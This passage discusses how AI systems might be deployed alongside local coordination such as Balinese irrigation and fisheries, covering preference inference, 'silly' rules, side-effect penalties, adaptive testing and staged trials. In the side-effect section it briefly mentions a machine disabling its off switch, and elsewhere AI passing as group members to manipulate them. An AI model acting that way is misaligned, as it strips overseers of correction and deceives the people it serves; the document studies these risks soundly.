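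No single answer shows whether a coordination system works. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, this time counting a case as successful only if it also had no problems with conflict or trust. Successful cases had 8.7 of the 11 features on average, and failed ones had 4.3. Every case with ten or more succeeded. But 30% of the irrigation systems with fewer than six also succeeded, so a low score is weak evidence that there is nothing to protect. Two features mattered in every sector studied: rules that suit local conditions, and benefits that match contributions.

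The records behind these counts have large gaps. Only 27 of the 69 cases had an answer to every question, and 13 of the 20 fisheries had no record of whether the monitors were accountable to the users. Baggio and colleagues also disagreed with some of the earlier coding of the same cases, which suggests that two investigators using the same checklist could reach different conclusions about the same village.

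An investigator who takes the checklist too literally will overlook coordination that takes an unfamiliar form. Cox and colleagues give several examples. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section completely before moving to the next, so everyone can see who is taking water. An official who asked for the name of the monitor might conclude that nobody monitors. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so they would fail the question about boundaries. Villagers in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time reaching a consensus rather than impose penalties.

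The opposite mistake is to treat a feature that exists only on paper as evidence of working coordination. A village assembly may decide nothing, or a few powerful families may control it. A feature can even be a sign of trouble. A study of 95 community forests in India found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage.

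Asking what happened the last time someone took water out of turn is likely to reveal more than asking whether the association has penalties, because a question about a particular event is harder to answer by reciting a formal rule. An investigator should also attend a meeting, and should return in a dry year because some agreements matter only when water is short. People in different positions should answer separately, as upstream and downstream farmers did in Lansing's survey.

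Whether a system counts as working also depends partly on whom the investigator asks. Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of success, and that people in the same case may disagree about whether an outcome is a success. At Argali in Nepal, members of the canal association would describe a well-run system, while the low-caste families without irrigated land would describe it differently.

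### Inferring what people have preserved

People don't mention some of what they value in interviews, because they take it for granted. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to infer such preferences from the state of a machine's surroundings when it arrives. They reason that people have already arranged those surroundings to suit themselves, so their state is evidence of what people want.

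Their main example is a robot in a room with a vase. Its owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break anything on the way. The vase stands on the shortest path. It is still intact although Alice has been moving around the room for some time, which suggests that she has been avoiding it. The algorithm turns this into a calculation:

1. The designers list features of the room, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on the carpet.
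2. The algorithm gives each feature a weight, positive if Alice likes it and negative if she dislikes it.
3. It works out every way Alice could have behaved with those weights, assuming that she usually, but not always, chose the better action.
4. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the present room more probable, and repeats the calculation until it can improve no further.
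6. It adds the inferred weights to the goal Alice stated, and the robot acts on the combination.

Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. After one crossing, an intact vase is about twice as likely if she cares. After ten, it is more than 900 times as likely, because a careless Alice would get through ten crossings without breaking it only about once in a thousand tries. The carpet looks the same whether or not she walked on it, so its condition isn't evidence of whether she cares about it.

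The algorithm did well in most of Shah and colleagues' small simulated worlds. When the robot had no instructions but found apples in a basket, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In a room with a moving toy train, it left the train alone. A simpler method that penalized every change broke the train in order to keep it in the same place. (Penalties for side effects have more refined versions, which suit deployment better than detection.)

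Irrigation would be much harder, because the algorithm needs a model of how the world works before it can reconstruct the past. To infer from a fallow field that farmers want to starve pests, it would need a model in which pests starve when neighbouring fields are empty, a fact the planners in Bali did not know. It also assigns weights only to features its designers have listed, so it cannot infer that farmers care about pest numbers if nobody has listed them.

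The example of Alice also involves only one person, whereas the state of a canal results from bargains between people with different interests and unequal power. An algorithm that treated them as one person might infer from dry fields at Argali that the community wants low-caste families to go without water. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals, but leave this to later work.

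In one test, the algorithm failed even though all its assumptions were true. The vase stood where Alice would never have passed on her way to the door, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm therefore gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. The robot was safer when the algorithm did not know where Alice had started, because the algorithm then considered histories in which she might have hit the vase, and the robot avoided it.

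Shah and colleagues use oxygen to illustrate a related limit. People want the air to contain it, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Rice farmers similarly benefit from wasps that eat planthoppers. Before farmers had modern insecticides, they had little chance to wipe out the wasps, so the wasps' survival was not evidence that anyone valued them. The method is therefore weakest at identifying what to protect from a new technology, which is where it might seem most useful. A new technology is dangerous partly because it can destroy things that nobody could destroy before, and the survival of those things does not show that anyone valued them.

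Later research has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits the idea into a general theory that treats demonstrations, corrections and the state of a room as choices that reveal what a person wants. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-written features and the known rules of the world with learned ones, and simulates backwards from the present. From a few snapshots of a simulated running animal, sometimes just one, it recovers a fairly good imitation of the movement. It also concludes that the state of the world cannot completely replace direct information about what people want. These tests involve simulated bodies and rooms, so the method needs more development before it can support reliable conclusions about a village. For now, it is mainly useful for prompting investigators to ask what in a place would probably have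 broken by now if people had not been taking care of it.

### Rules that look pointless

An optimizer is most likely to discard a custom that takes time and appears to achieve nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give a reason to hesitate. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as a speed limit does, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. The people who follow a "silly" rule may not consider it silly.

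One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man made very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he did not socialize with the rest of the village. A machine that learned only how to make an arrow fly would break the same rules.

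Silly rules may help people find out whether their neighbours enforce the important ones. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, each group has 100 members, some of whom punish anyone who breaks a rule. When an important rule applies, a potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the proportion of punishers, but they learn about it from every encounter, including those that involve a silly rule.

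Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but a shock has left members unsure of that share. In the simulation, such a member's belief carries only as much weight as two encounters, 1.2 with punishers and 0.8 with non-punishers. After meeting one bystander who doesn't punish, the member puts the share of punishers at 1.2/3, or 40%, and may leave a group worth staying in. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, the same member typically sees ten bystanders for every encounter that involves an important rule. Six punishers among those ten would bring the estimate back to 7.2/12, or 60%.

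In the simulations, about three-quarters of the groups in which silly rules made up 90% of encounters survived 250 time steps after such a shock, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the real share of punishers fell to 40%, so that membership did more harm than good, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

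These benefits disappear if the rules are too burdensome or if people already know how many others will punish violations. When members were confident about the share of punishers, extra silly rules only lowered payoffs, and groups that had many of them shrank or collapsed more often. If signalling a willingness to punish lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 each time, the punisher loses 0.2 over ten encounters but expects to gain only about 0.1 from the one important encounter among them. The Awá's arrows fit this account less well than they first seem to, because hours of daily work are a lot of effort for a signal.

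Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested a different benefit, practice. Their simulated agents collect 24 kinds of berries, one of which is poisonous. The poison cuts the value of every further berry from 4 points to 1, but it takes effect 100 steps later, so agents can hardly tell which berry was to blame. In some groups, an agent that eats the poisonous berry looks a different colour to the others, who earn 15 points for punishing it. In other groups, the same happens to an agent that eats one particular harmless berry.

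Groups without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with both the useful taboo and the harmless one avoided it better than groups with only the useful one, because the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing, and they were less likely to start punishing the innocent. But each punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Groups with the harmless taboo had higher total earnings only in the middle of training, and the advantage had gone by the end.

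A later version of this research, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to follow and enforce rules in general. A related study of people, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, examines whether those who watch others punish certain violations learn a general approach that they apply to new ones.

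None of this establishes why any real ritual exists. The researchers supplied the rules in both simulations, so the results can't explain how groups come to have them, and the simulated agents attach no meaning to what they do. Balinese farmers who bring offerings to a water temple may see who takes part, which could help them judge whether neighbours will keep to the schedule. This account is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. If it is right, dropping the ceremonies should do little harm in calm years and more harm when newcomers arrive or a drought makes people doubt one another.

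A rule can also look pointless because an outsider doesn't know what it does. Köster and colleagues mention people in Latin America who add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize and usually can't explain why. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents the disease pellagra. Outsiders likewise didn't know that the temple calendar in Bali helped control pests. An investigator therefore has to look for a direct effect before considering what a rule might signal, and do so over a period long enough for a slow effect to appear.

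The research doesn't justify preserving every custom. A rule that keeps low-caste families from getting water is not silly in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense, because it harms those families. If a group needs low-stakes occasions to see who enforces its rules, it can find some that don't harm anyone.

### What language models can add

Language models can read far more local material than a visiting team, including minutes, records of fines and old reports in languages the team doesn't speak. This would have helped in Bali. In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, the island's largest rice-growing district, blamed the pest outbreak on farmers who planted continuously or without a coordinated schedule. Lansing and colleagues cite the department's report, which has an Indonesian title. A model asked to collect every local explanation for the pests could have shown the foreign consultants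 this report and Poffenberger and Zurbuchen's 1980 account.

Records can also be incomplete or out of date. An association's officers write its minutes, which seldom mention people without a vote. Old texts may describe rules that nobody follows anymore, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on such texts could perpetuate obsolete norms.

Language models still find it difficult to work out the rules by watching people. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group of models discussing exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer that broke the rule got no help or explanation from the others. Models that had only a record of earlier discussions, including some of the most capable available, largely failed to learn the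 rule. Extra software that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group helped considerably, though results varied widely with the kind of rule.

The models also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one test the only rule was to include a symbol, but the model's written description of the rule added another symbol and two words that individual members happened to use. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most newcomers copied these too and ran out of space. When the best-performing model did the editing, correct answers and compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half. Children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

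A model that compiled a village's rules in this way might list a respected farmer's personal habits as rules, alongside the agreement on water. If it acted on this list, it could create new rules. In the simulations of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents that inferred norms from one another's behaviour and then complied with them settled on shared norms even when they started with none.

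Unlike Wynn and colleagues' newcomers, an interviewer can check a supposed rule by asking what happens to someone who ignores it and whether anyone has ever objected. Language models could ask these questions of every household in its own language, whereas a human team might reach only the leaders. But people may say less or answer differently if they think their answers will go to the ministry or company that wants to change the system. An investigator would need to compare some of the answers with those given to a trusted local person.

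### The risks of making arrangements visible

A good description of local coordination is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it. A map of Maine's harbour territories that named the people who defend them would help prosecutors, because defending a territory can involve cutting another fisher's gear, which is a crime. In Valença, a chart showing which spots fill with fish on which tides would have been very useful to the owners of the nylon nets. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers lose bargaining power within a firm once headquarters can own knowledge that only the managers used to have. Wynn and colleagues write that AI systems able to pick up a group's unspoken conventions could use them to pass as members and manipulate the others.

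Writing a rule down can also change how it works. Herders in the Sahel can renegotiate access in a dry year because their boundaries are loose. Once an official map shows a boundary, the group that gains from it has a reason to insist on it. The same could happen if someone wrote down a promise between two subaks that both understood to apply only while the pests were bad.

Secrecy also does harm, often to the people a local arrangement treats worst. Families at Argali without irrigation rights might gain from a public record of who gets water. Subak leaders in Bali gained from having irrigation maps to show officials, but they drew the maps themselves and could decide what to include.

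The CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples are one model for sharing that control. Garrido-Merchán describes them as asserting collective control over data as well as individual control. Applied to a canal or a fishery, they would let the users decide as a group what an investigator may record, who keeps the records and who may see them. The investigator should still talk to people outside the group's leadership and protect what they say from the leaders as well as from outsiders.

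An optimizer often needs only a small part of what an investigator could find out. A subak, a Balinese irrigation association, could give the controller of an automatic floodgate the dates when the gate must stay shut, without recording which farmers gave way to whom at the meeting where they set those dates.

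## How to deploy AI beside working coordination, and when to replace it

Once investigators have found coordination that works, someone has to decide whether an AI system should leave it alone, support it or replace it. That depends partly on how much deference existing arrangements deserve, which scholars have debated since long before modern AI.

### How much deference existing arrangements deserve

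The best-known case for deference is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott. Scott argued that states simplify what they govern so that officials can see and count it, which he called making society "legible". One of his main examples is 18th-century German forestry. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) describes how Prussian planners cleared mixed woodland and planted identical Norway spruces in a grid, because that tree yielded timber fastest. The new forests were easy to map and cut down, and earned more money at first, but they were less resistant to disease than the old ones.

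Scott's other cases include Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of villagers in Ethiopia, where one farmer had to move a well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with its neighbours. He thought such schemes were most dangerous when a powerful state faces a weak society. He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge they destroy, which is close to what Hayek wanted planners to leave to the man on the spot. Brad DeLong's *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) accordingly places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian economists' long campaign against central planning. But Scott also distrusted markets, and called global capitalism perhaps the strongest force for uniformity. His worry therefore extends to a company that spreads one AI system everywhere without a state's help.

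The economist Paul Seabright replied in a 1999 review for the London Review of Books that Scott had run two arguments together. He finds the first compelling, which is that some planners failed because they assumed that whatever looked neat would also work. But he thinks Scott hints at the second, that plans built on simplification are bound to fail, without proving it. Seabright calls the book's last chapter "a hymn to metis" and points out that folk wisdom in many poor countries still allows people to cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusty sickles. Infant mortality has fallen dramatically, almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health displaced such practices.

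Seabright also describes a couple with no wine-making experience who followed two professors' advice on where and how to plant a vineyard in southern France. Critics compared their wine to Château Lafite. The vineyard is weak evidence because it is one success by wealthy owners and replaced no arrangement among neighbours. The fall in infant mortality is much stronger evidence, and it suggests when replacement is likely to go well. Counting infant deaths leaves out little that parents care about, so a programme that lowers the count is unlikely to be harming them in some other way.

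As Seabright complains, Scott never makes clear whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. A planner has to ask the same question about replacing any local arrangement, and the answer may be to keep part of each system. Balinese farmers, for example, kept the new rice but went back to coordinating their planting.

Some arrangements should be changed or replaced. An arrangement can last for centuries because the people it harms have nowhere else to go, as at Argali, where low-caste families have gone without irrigation water. Even a fair arrangement may be unable to protect a shared resource. Drawing lots for trap sites, for example, could not have stopped offshore trawlers from overfishing Newfoundland's cod. A long history is therefore a good reason to test an arrangement before replacing it, but it doesn't prove that the arrangement should be kept.

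### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to make AI systems more cautious by lowering a system's score when it disturbs things outside its task. Designers then don't have to list everything it might damage. The score becomes *r* − β*d*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the disturbance and β sets how much disturbance matters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure disturbance by the situations that the machine can no longer bring about. Their measure, relative reachability, is

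*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*c*; *s*), 0)

Here *c* is the current state of the world and *b* is the baseline, the state it would be in if the machine had done nothing. R(*b*; *s*) is how easily the machine could get from *b* to another state *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The sum covers all |*S*| possible states.

Suppose an AI system controls a canal gate. A stone divider splits the water between two villages, whose farmers meet every year to agree on planting dates. The divider is either whole or broken, and the farmers either meet or don't, which makes four states. At first the AI can bring about any of them. If it breaks the divider, which it cannot rebuild, it can no longer bring about the two states with a whole divider, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.50.

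The controller could also impose a timetable that leaves the farmers nothing to decide, so they stop meeting. The penalty for this depends on how the designers modelled the farmers.

| Action | Model knows that farmers won't resume meeting | Model assumes that they would resume | Model omits meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the divider | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| End the meetings | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
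| Do both | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If β is 4, the controller loses 2 points by breaking the divider, so it will do so only for a larger gain. Under either of the two faulty models, it would end the meetings for any gain, however small.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related penalty, attainable utility preservation. The designers give the machine some extra goals, which can be random, and penalize any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

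penalty = λ × Σ |Q*ᵢ*(action) − Q*ᵢ*(nothing)| / Σ Q*ᵢ*(nothing)

Q*ᵢ* is the expected score the machine could achieve on extra goal *i* after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Random goals can work because serious damage makes many goals harder to achieve at once. A factory robot that breaks a machine can no longer make any of the products that are made with it.

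Suppose the gate controller's extra goals are to fill an eastern pond, to fill a western pond and to hold water back, and that each is worth 10 if the controller does nothing. Breaking the divider changes these values to 4, 12 and 10. The changes of 6, 2 and 0 add up to 8, so the penalty is 8/30 of λ. The penalty includes the rise from 10 to 12 as well as the fall from 10 to 4, because a machine that gains abilities, for instance by disabling its off switch, may be harder to correct. But the farmers' meetings again don't affect the penalty, because the controller can fill either pond without them.

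The method reduces some kinds of damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in a computer game where patterns of living cells grow and die on a grid, using a single extra goal that nobody had chosen by hand. On one task, the penalized agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving. They "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent", so these results provide no evidence about habits that people share.

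Habits are also hard to protect because they erode slowly. The penalty can account for later effects by comparing what would follow from an action with what would follow from doing nothing, but it gives distant effects less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step and one decision a day, harm that begins after a year counts for 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, of its full size. If farmers took several years to abandon a meeting, the loss would barely affect the score.

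Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties that compared the world with its starting state, and some led the agent to take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. A gate controller built that way would have a reason to stop farmers from changing their own rules. Krakovna's team therefore prefers to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. But any decline already under way then becomes part of the baseline, even if the controller's earlier actions caused it.

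*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to protecting people by adding their expected future welfare to the machine's score. One version counts only losses, and another counts only the person who would be worst off. A controller like this could account for the harvest a downstream farmer would lose. However, the method assumes that people don't change how they decide what to do, so it would miss a farmer who stopped trusting the neighbours and began to treat them differently.

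All these penalties become harder to use once an AI system is in charge. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that it would crash a car on a motorway. Leaving a canal gate alone during a flood could be just as dangerous. Penalties that treat every change alike also discourage good changes, such as sending water to families who never had any. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a human. A gate controller could then refer unusual decisions to the farmers' association, but it would still miss effects it had not been built to detect.

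Tests of today's AI agents have a similar gap. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that recent evaluations of side effects focus on actions that directly change the state of a system. An agent could pass such a test and still give people less reason to talk to one another.

### Testing AI among people who adapt

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a fixed test cannot show how an AI system will perform among people who respond to it. They describe an evaluation as a set of situations and a rule for scoring what the system does in them. In a static evaluation, the situations stay the same whatever the system does. In a dynamic evaluation, they depend on the system, because the other participants learn from its behaviour and change their own.

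They also argue that when an optimizer ignores these responses, a change that raises its test score can lower its real performance. Suppose old records show that upstream farmers leave 10 units of their water unused each season. An optimizer reassigns this water to other fields, where each unit produces one more sack of rice, so a test on the records predicts a gain of 10 sacks. But the upstream farmers may have been leaving the water as a favour to particular neighbours, so the real result depends on what the upstream farmers do next.

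| Upstream farmers' response to each reassigned unit | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Take back half a unit | 10 | 5 |
| Take back one and a half units | 10 | −5 |
| Release another fifth of a unit | 10 | 12 |

In the third row, the optimizer loses more the harder it pursues the apparent saving. The last row shows the weakest part of the argument. Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimization undermines itself if other people's responses harm whoever deployed the system by more than the direct gain. They assume this harm and do not show that it is usual. People sometimes respond helpfully: in Pakistan, weather forecasts prompted farmers to talk more, and in Koster's resource game, groups earned more as they got used to the AI manager. Many of Trivedi and colleagues' examples involve rivals, such as trading programs and spammers trying to outwit search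 engines, whereas neighbours on a canal share some interests.

Trivedi and colleagues answer six objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| One well-designed system is easier to oversee than many interacting ones. | It will still meet people and systems that respond to it, and nothing will back it up if it fails. |
| Competition will remove uncooperative AI. | That requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, which AI systems often lack. |
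| AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination. | Smaller harms have appeared, and by the time the harm is undeniable, the technology will be hard to remove. |
| More capable AI will predict everyone's responses. | People respond to predictions too, and may reject decisions they had no part in. |
| Developers can train AI to cooperate. | They train it on feedback that does not respond to the AI as people would. |
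| Existing laws and institutions are enough. | A capable system can find gaps in rules faster than regulators close them. |

The reply about competition is less convincing for small communities, where people deal with the same neighbours for decades and know who broke a promise. The reply about prediction relies on the example of financial markets, where traders profit by doing what others don't expect. Farmers seldom gain by using water unpredictably, so a capable system might predict their behaviour quite well. The point about decisions that people had no part in is stronger because it would hold even if the predictions were perfect. A small trial can produce evidence before anyone depends on the technology, so people need not wait until harm is undeniable.

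Dynamic evaluation is difficult in practice. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that no current method meets all their requirements, which include participants who adapt realistically and scores that researchers can compare between runs. For a canal or a workplace, the most suitable method they list is to bring the same people back for several sessions, with time to adapt in between. Simulated people would be cheaper, but *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that language-model agents showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between humans, even though they moved towards their partners' choices about as much as humans did. A simulated village could therefore match the average behaviour of a real one but leave out the bargaining that the test needs to examine.

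### Advice and staged trials

The evidence for practical safeguards is mostly indirect. It comes largely from places that happened to have them, since few of the cases involve giving a safeguard to some groups and not others.

An AI system that advises people leaves them free to use what they know. Trivedi and colleagues favour tools that present options over tools that make the whole decision, but add that people need enough skill and information to judge the advice. They cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual GPS users formed weaker mental maps. That research concerns individual skill, but people who seldom share out water themselves could similarly lose the ability to do it.

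When an AI only gives advice, its benefit is lost if it is right and people ignore it. The vending-machine experiment suggests limiting how often people can overrule it. Competition adds another drawback. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more control to AI. This pressure should be weaker on a canal, because farmers cannot easily switch to another one, although their rice still has to compete on price.

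Before an AI system spreads, its sponsors can introduce it at randomly chosen sites and compare them with other sites. They need to assign whole canals or workplaces, because assigning individuals would hide any harm to the coordination between them. Such a trial needs many sites. If harvests at the tail end of canals have a standard deviation of 20%, researchers would need about 63 canals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. Measuring harvests beforehand would reduce this to about 32 per group if earlier and later harvests had a correlation of 0.7.

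Even 64 canals is more than three times the number in Nepal's Sindhupalchok project. A single valley could not provide that many, and canals that draw on the same river would have to be in the same group. Sites also miss any benefit while they wait. But an agency that plans to install a system everywhere can seldom do it in one season, so it could randomize the order for little extra money.

### Refusal and legal standing

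A right to refuse lets people act on knowledge they cannot put into words or were never asked for. Farmers in the Sindhupalchok project could decline to take part, and irrigation communities around Valencia could redesign their fertilizer system. Neither case proves that the right caused the good results, since groups organized enough to use it may have done well anyway.

Refusal can also protect the wrong people. Suppose a canal serves 60 households upstream and 40 downstream. If a simple majority decides, the upstream households can accept a system that takes the others' water. If each group must approve separately, the downstream households can reject that system, but 21 of them can also block a change that the other 79 households want. Separate approval is probably worth the delay when a system could shift water from one group to the other, and unnecessary for a tool that only reports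 the weather.

A group can more easily use its right to refuse if the law gives it a formal role, as Maine's zone law does for lobster fishers. For a group affected by an AI system, that role could include the right to see what the system optimizes, demand reasons for a decision and appeal it.

Kulveit and colleagues give another reason for such rights. They think that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. Downstream farmers in Nepal similarly lose bargaining power when a permanent weir replaces their labour, and a legal right to water could make up for that loss. But the right would protect them only as far as a court or agency enforced it, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the wider loss of protection.

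Legal standing tends to freeze boundaries and membership that people used to renegotiate, and it can entrench whoever is in charge when the law passes. If Nepal recognized Argali's canal association without changing the association's rules, families without irrigated land would find it even harder to get water. Lawmakers could recognize an association only if it gives such people a hearing.

### Keeping a way back

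Turner and colleagues wanted machines to preserve options because their designers might later discover they had set the wrong goal. People who deploy AI have the same reason to preserve the arrangement it replaces, and they can protect habits that no penalty in the software would detect. Balinese farmers could return to coordinated planting because the temples and subaks still existed, but Spanish communities that have abandoned their medieval canals for wells would find it harder to return to them.

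Keeping an arrangement alive takes practice in using it as well as written rules. An association could run its own schedule in one season out of five. If the AI raises the harvest by 5%, this practice lowers the average gain by one percentage point, to 4% a season. Suppose that a group without practice would lose 30% of its harvest in each of three seasons if it suddenly had to do without the AI, and that practice would prevent this. Practice would then avoid a total loss of 90 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the chance of having to do without the AI is more than about 1.1% a season. A supplier's bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a steep rise in fees could easily make the chance that high.

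Practising a return to the old system is less worthwhile where returning is easy or the old system was poor. It may also be unsafe where people's lives depend on the AI, in which case owners would have to use a simulation. In any case, owners should keep the old gates, boats or tools in working order until they no longer need them, and should budget for this from the start, because maintenance of idle equipment is an obvious thing to cut.

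### A test for replacement

Before an AI system permanently replaces a working arrangement, its sponsors should have to show five things:

1. The AI does better than the old arrangement on the sponsors' own measure, in a trial with comparison sites.
2. Every useful job that investigators found in the old arrangement still gets done, by the AI or by someone else.
3. The people in the weakest position, such as farmers at the tail end of a canal, are no worse off or have accepted compensation.
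4. The group can still share the resource and settle disputes when the AI is switched off for a season.
5. The people affected agree, including those who had no vote under the old arrangement.

For the second condition, researchers would measure things like pests, soil and repairs. They would also record who attends meetings, how often people break the rules, and how many disputes the group settles without officials. They need to start before the AI is deployed, because nobody can reliably reconstruct meeting attendance or levels of trust afterwards.

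The sponsors and users should agree before the trial on the largest loss they would accept. Otherwise, a small trial can pass because it is too imprecise to detect harm. Suppose the limit is a 5% fall in tail-end harvests, and the trial estimates a fall of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 7% rise. The system has not passed, even though the estimated fall is within the limit, because the interval includes falls of more than 5%.

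The trial has to include a bad year, since people depend most on each other when water or fish run short. If one year in five is dry, the chance of including a dry year is only 49% in a three-year trial, 67% in five years, and 89% in ten. A fixed end date is therefore a poor choice. The sponsors could run the trial for at least three years and keep the AI's authority provisional until the trial has included a dry year. They should also measure again several years after the first good results, because many of the early gains on the Sindhupalchok canals later faded.

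The company that sells the system and the agency that proposed it should not decide whether it has passed, because both gain from a favourable verdict. The existing leaders should not decide alone either. The users could vote, with separate counts for groups whose interests conflict, and an outside body could hear appeals from people who have no vote. If the old arrangement harms such people, that body should be able to order a change over the members' objections. The change need not involve AI. Giving landless families a share of the water, for example, would address their complaint more directly than a new scheduler would.

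Some problems are too urgent for a long trial. When a fish stock is collapsing, each year of delay may do more damage than a badly designed limit. An authority could immediately limit the total catch for a fixed term, while fishers still decide among themselves who fishes where. To keep the limit after that term, the authority would have to win the fishers' approval or show an independent body that the danger remains. Otherwise, control would return to the fishers.
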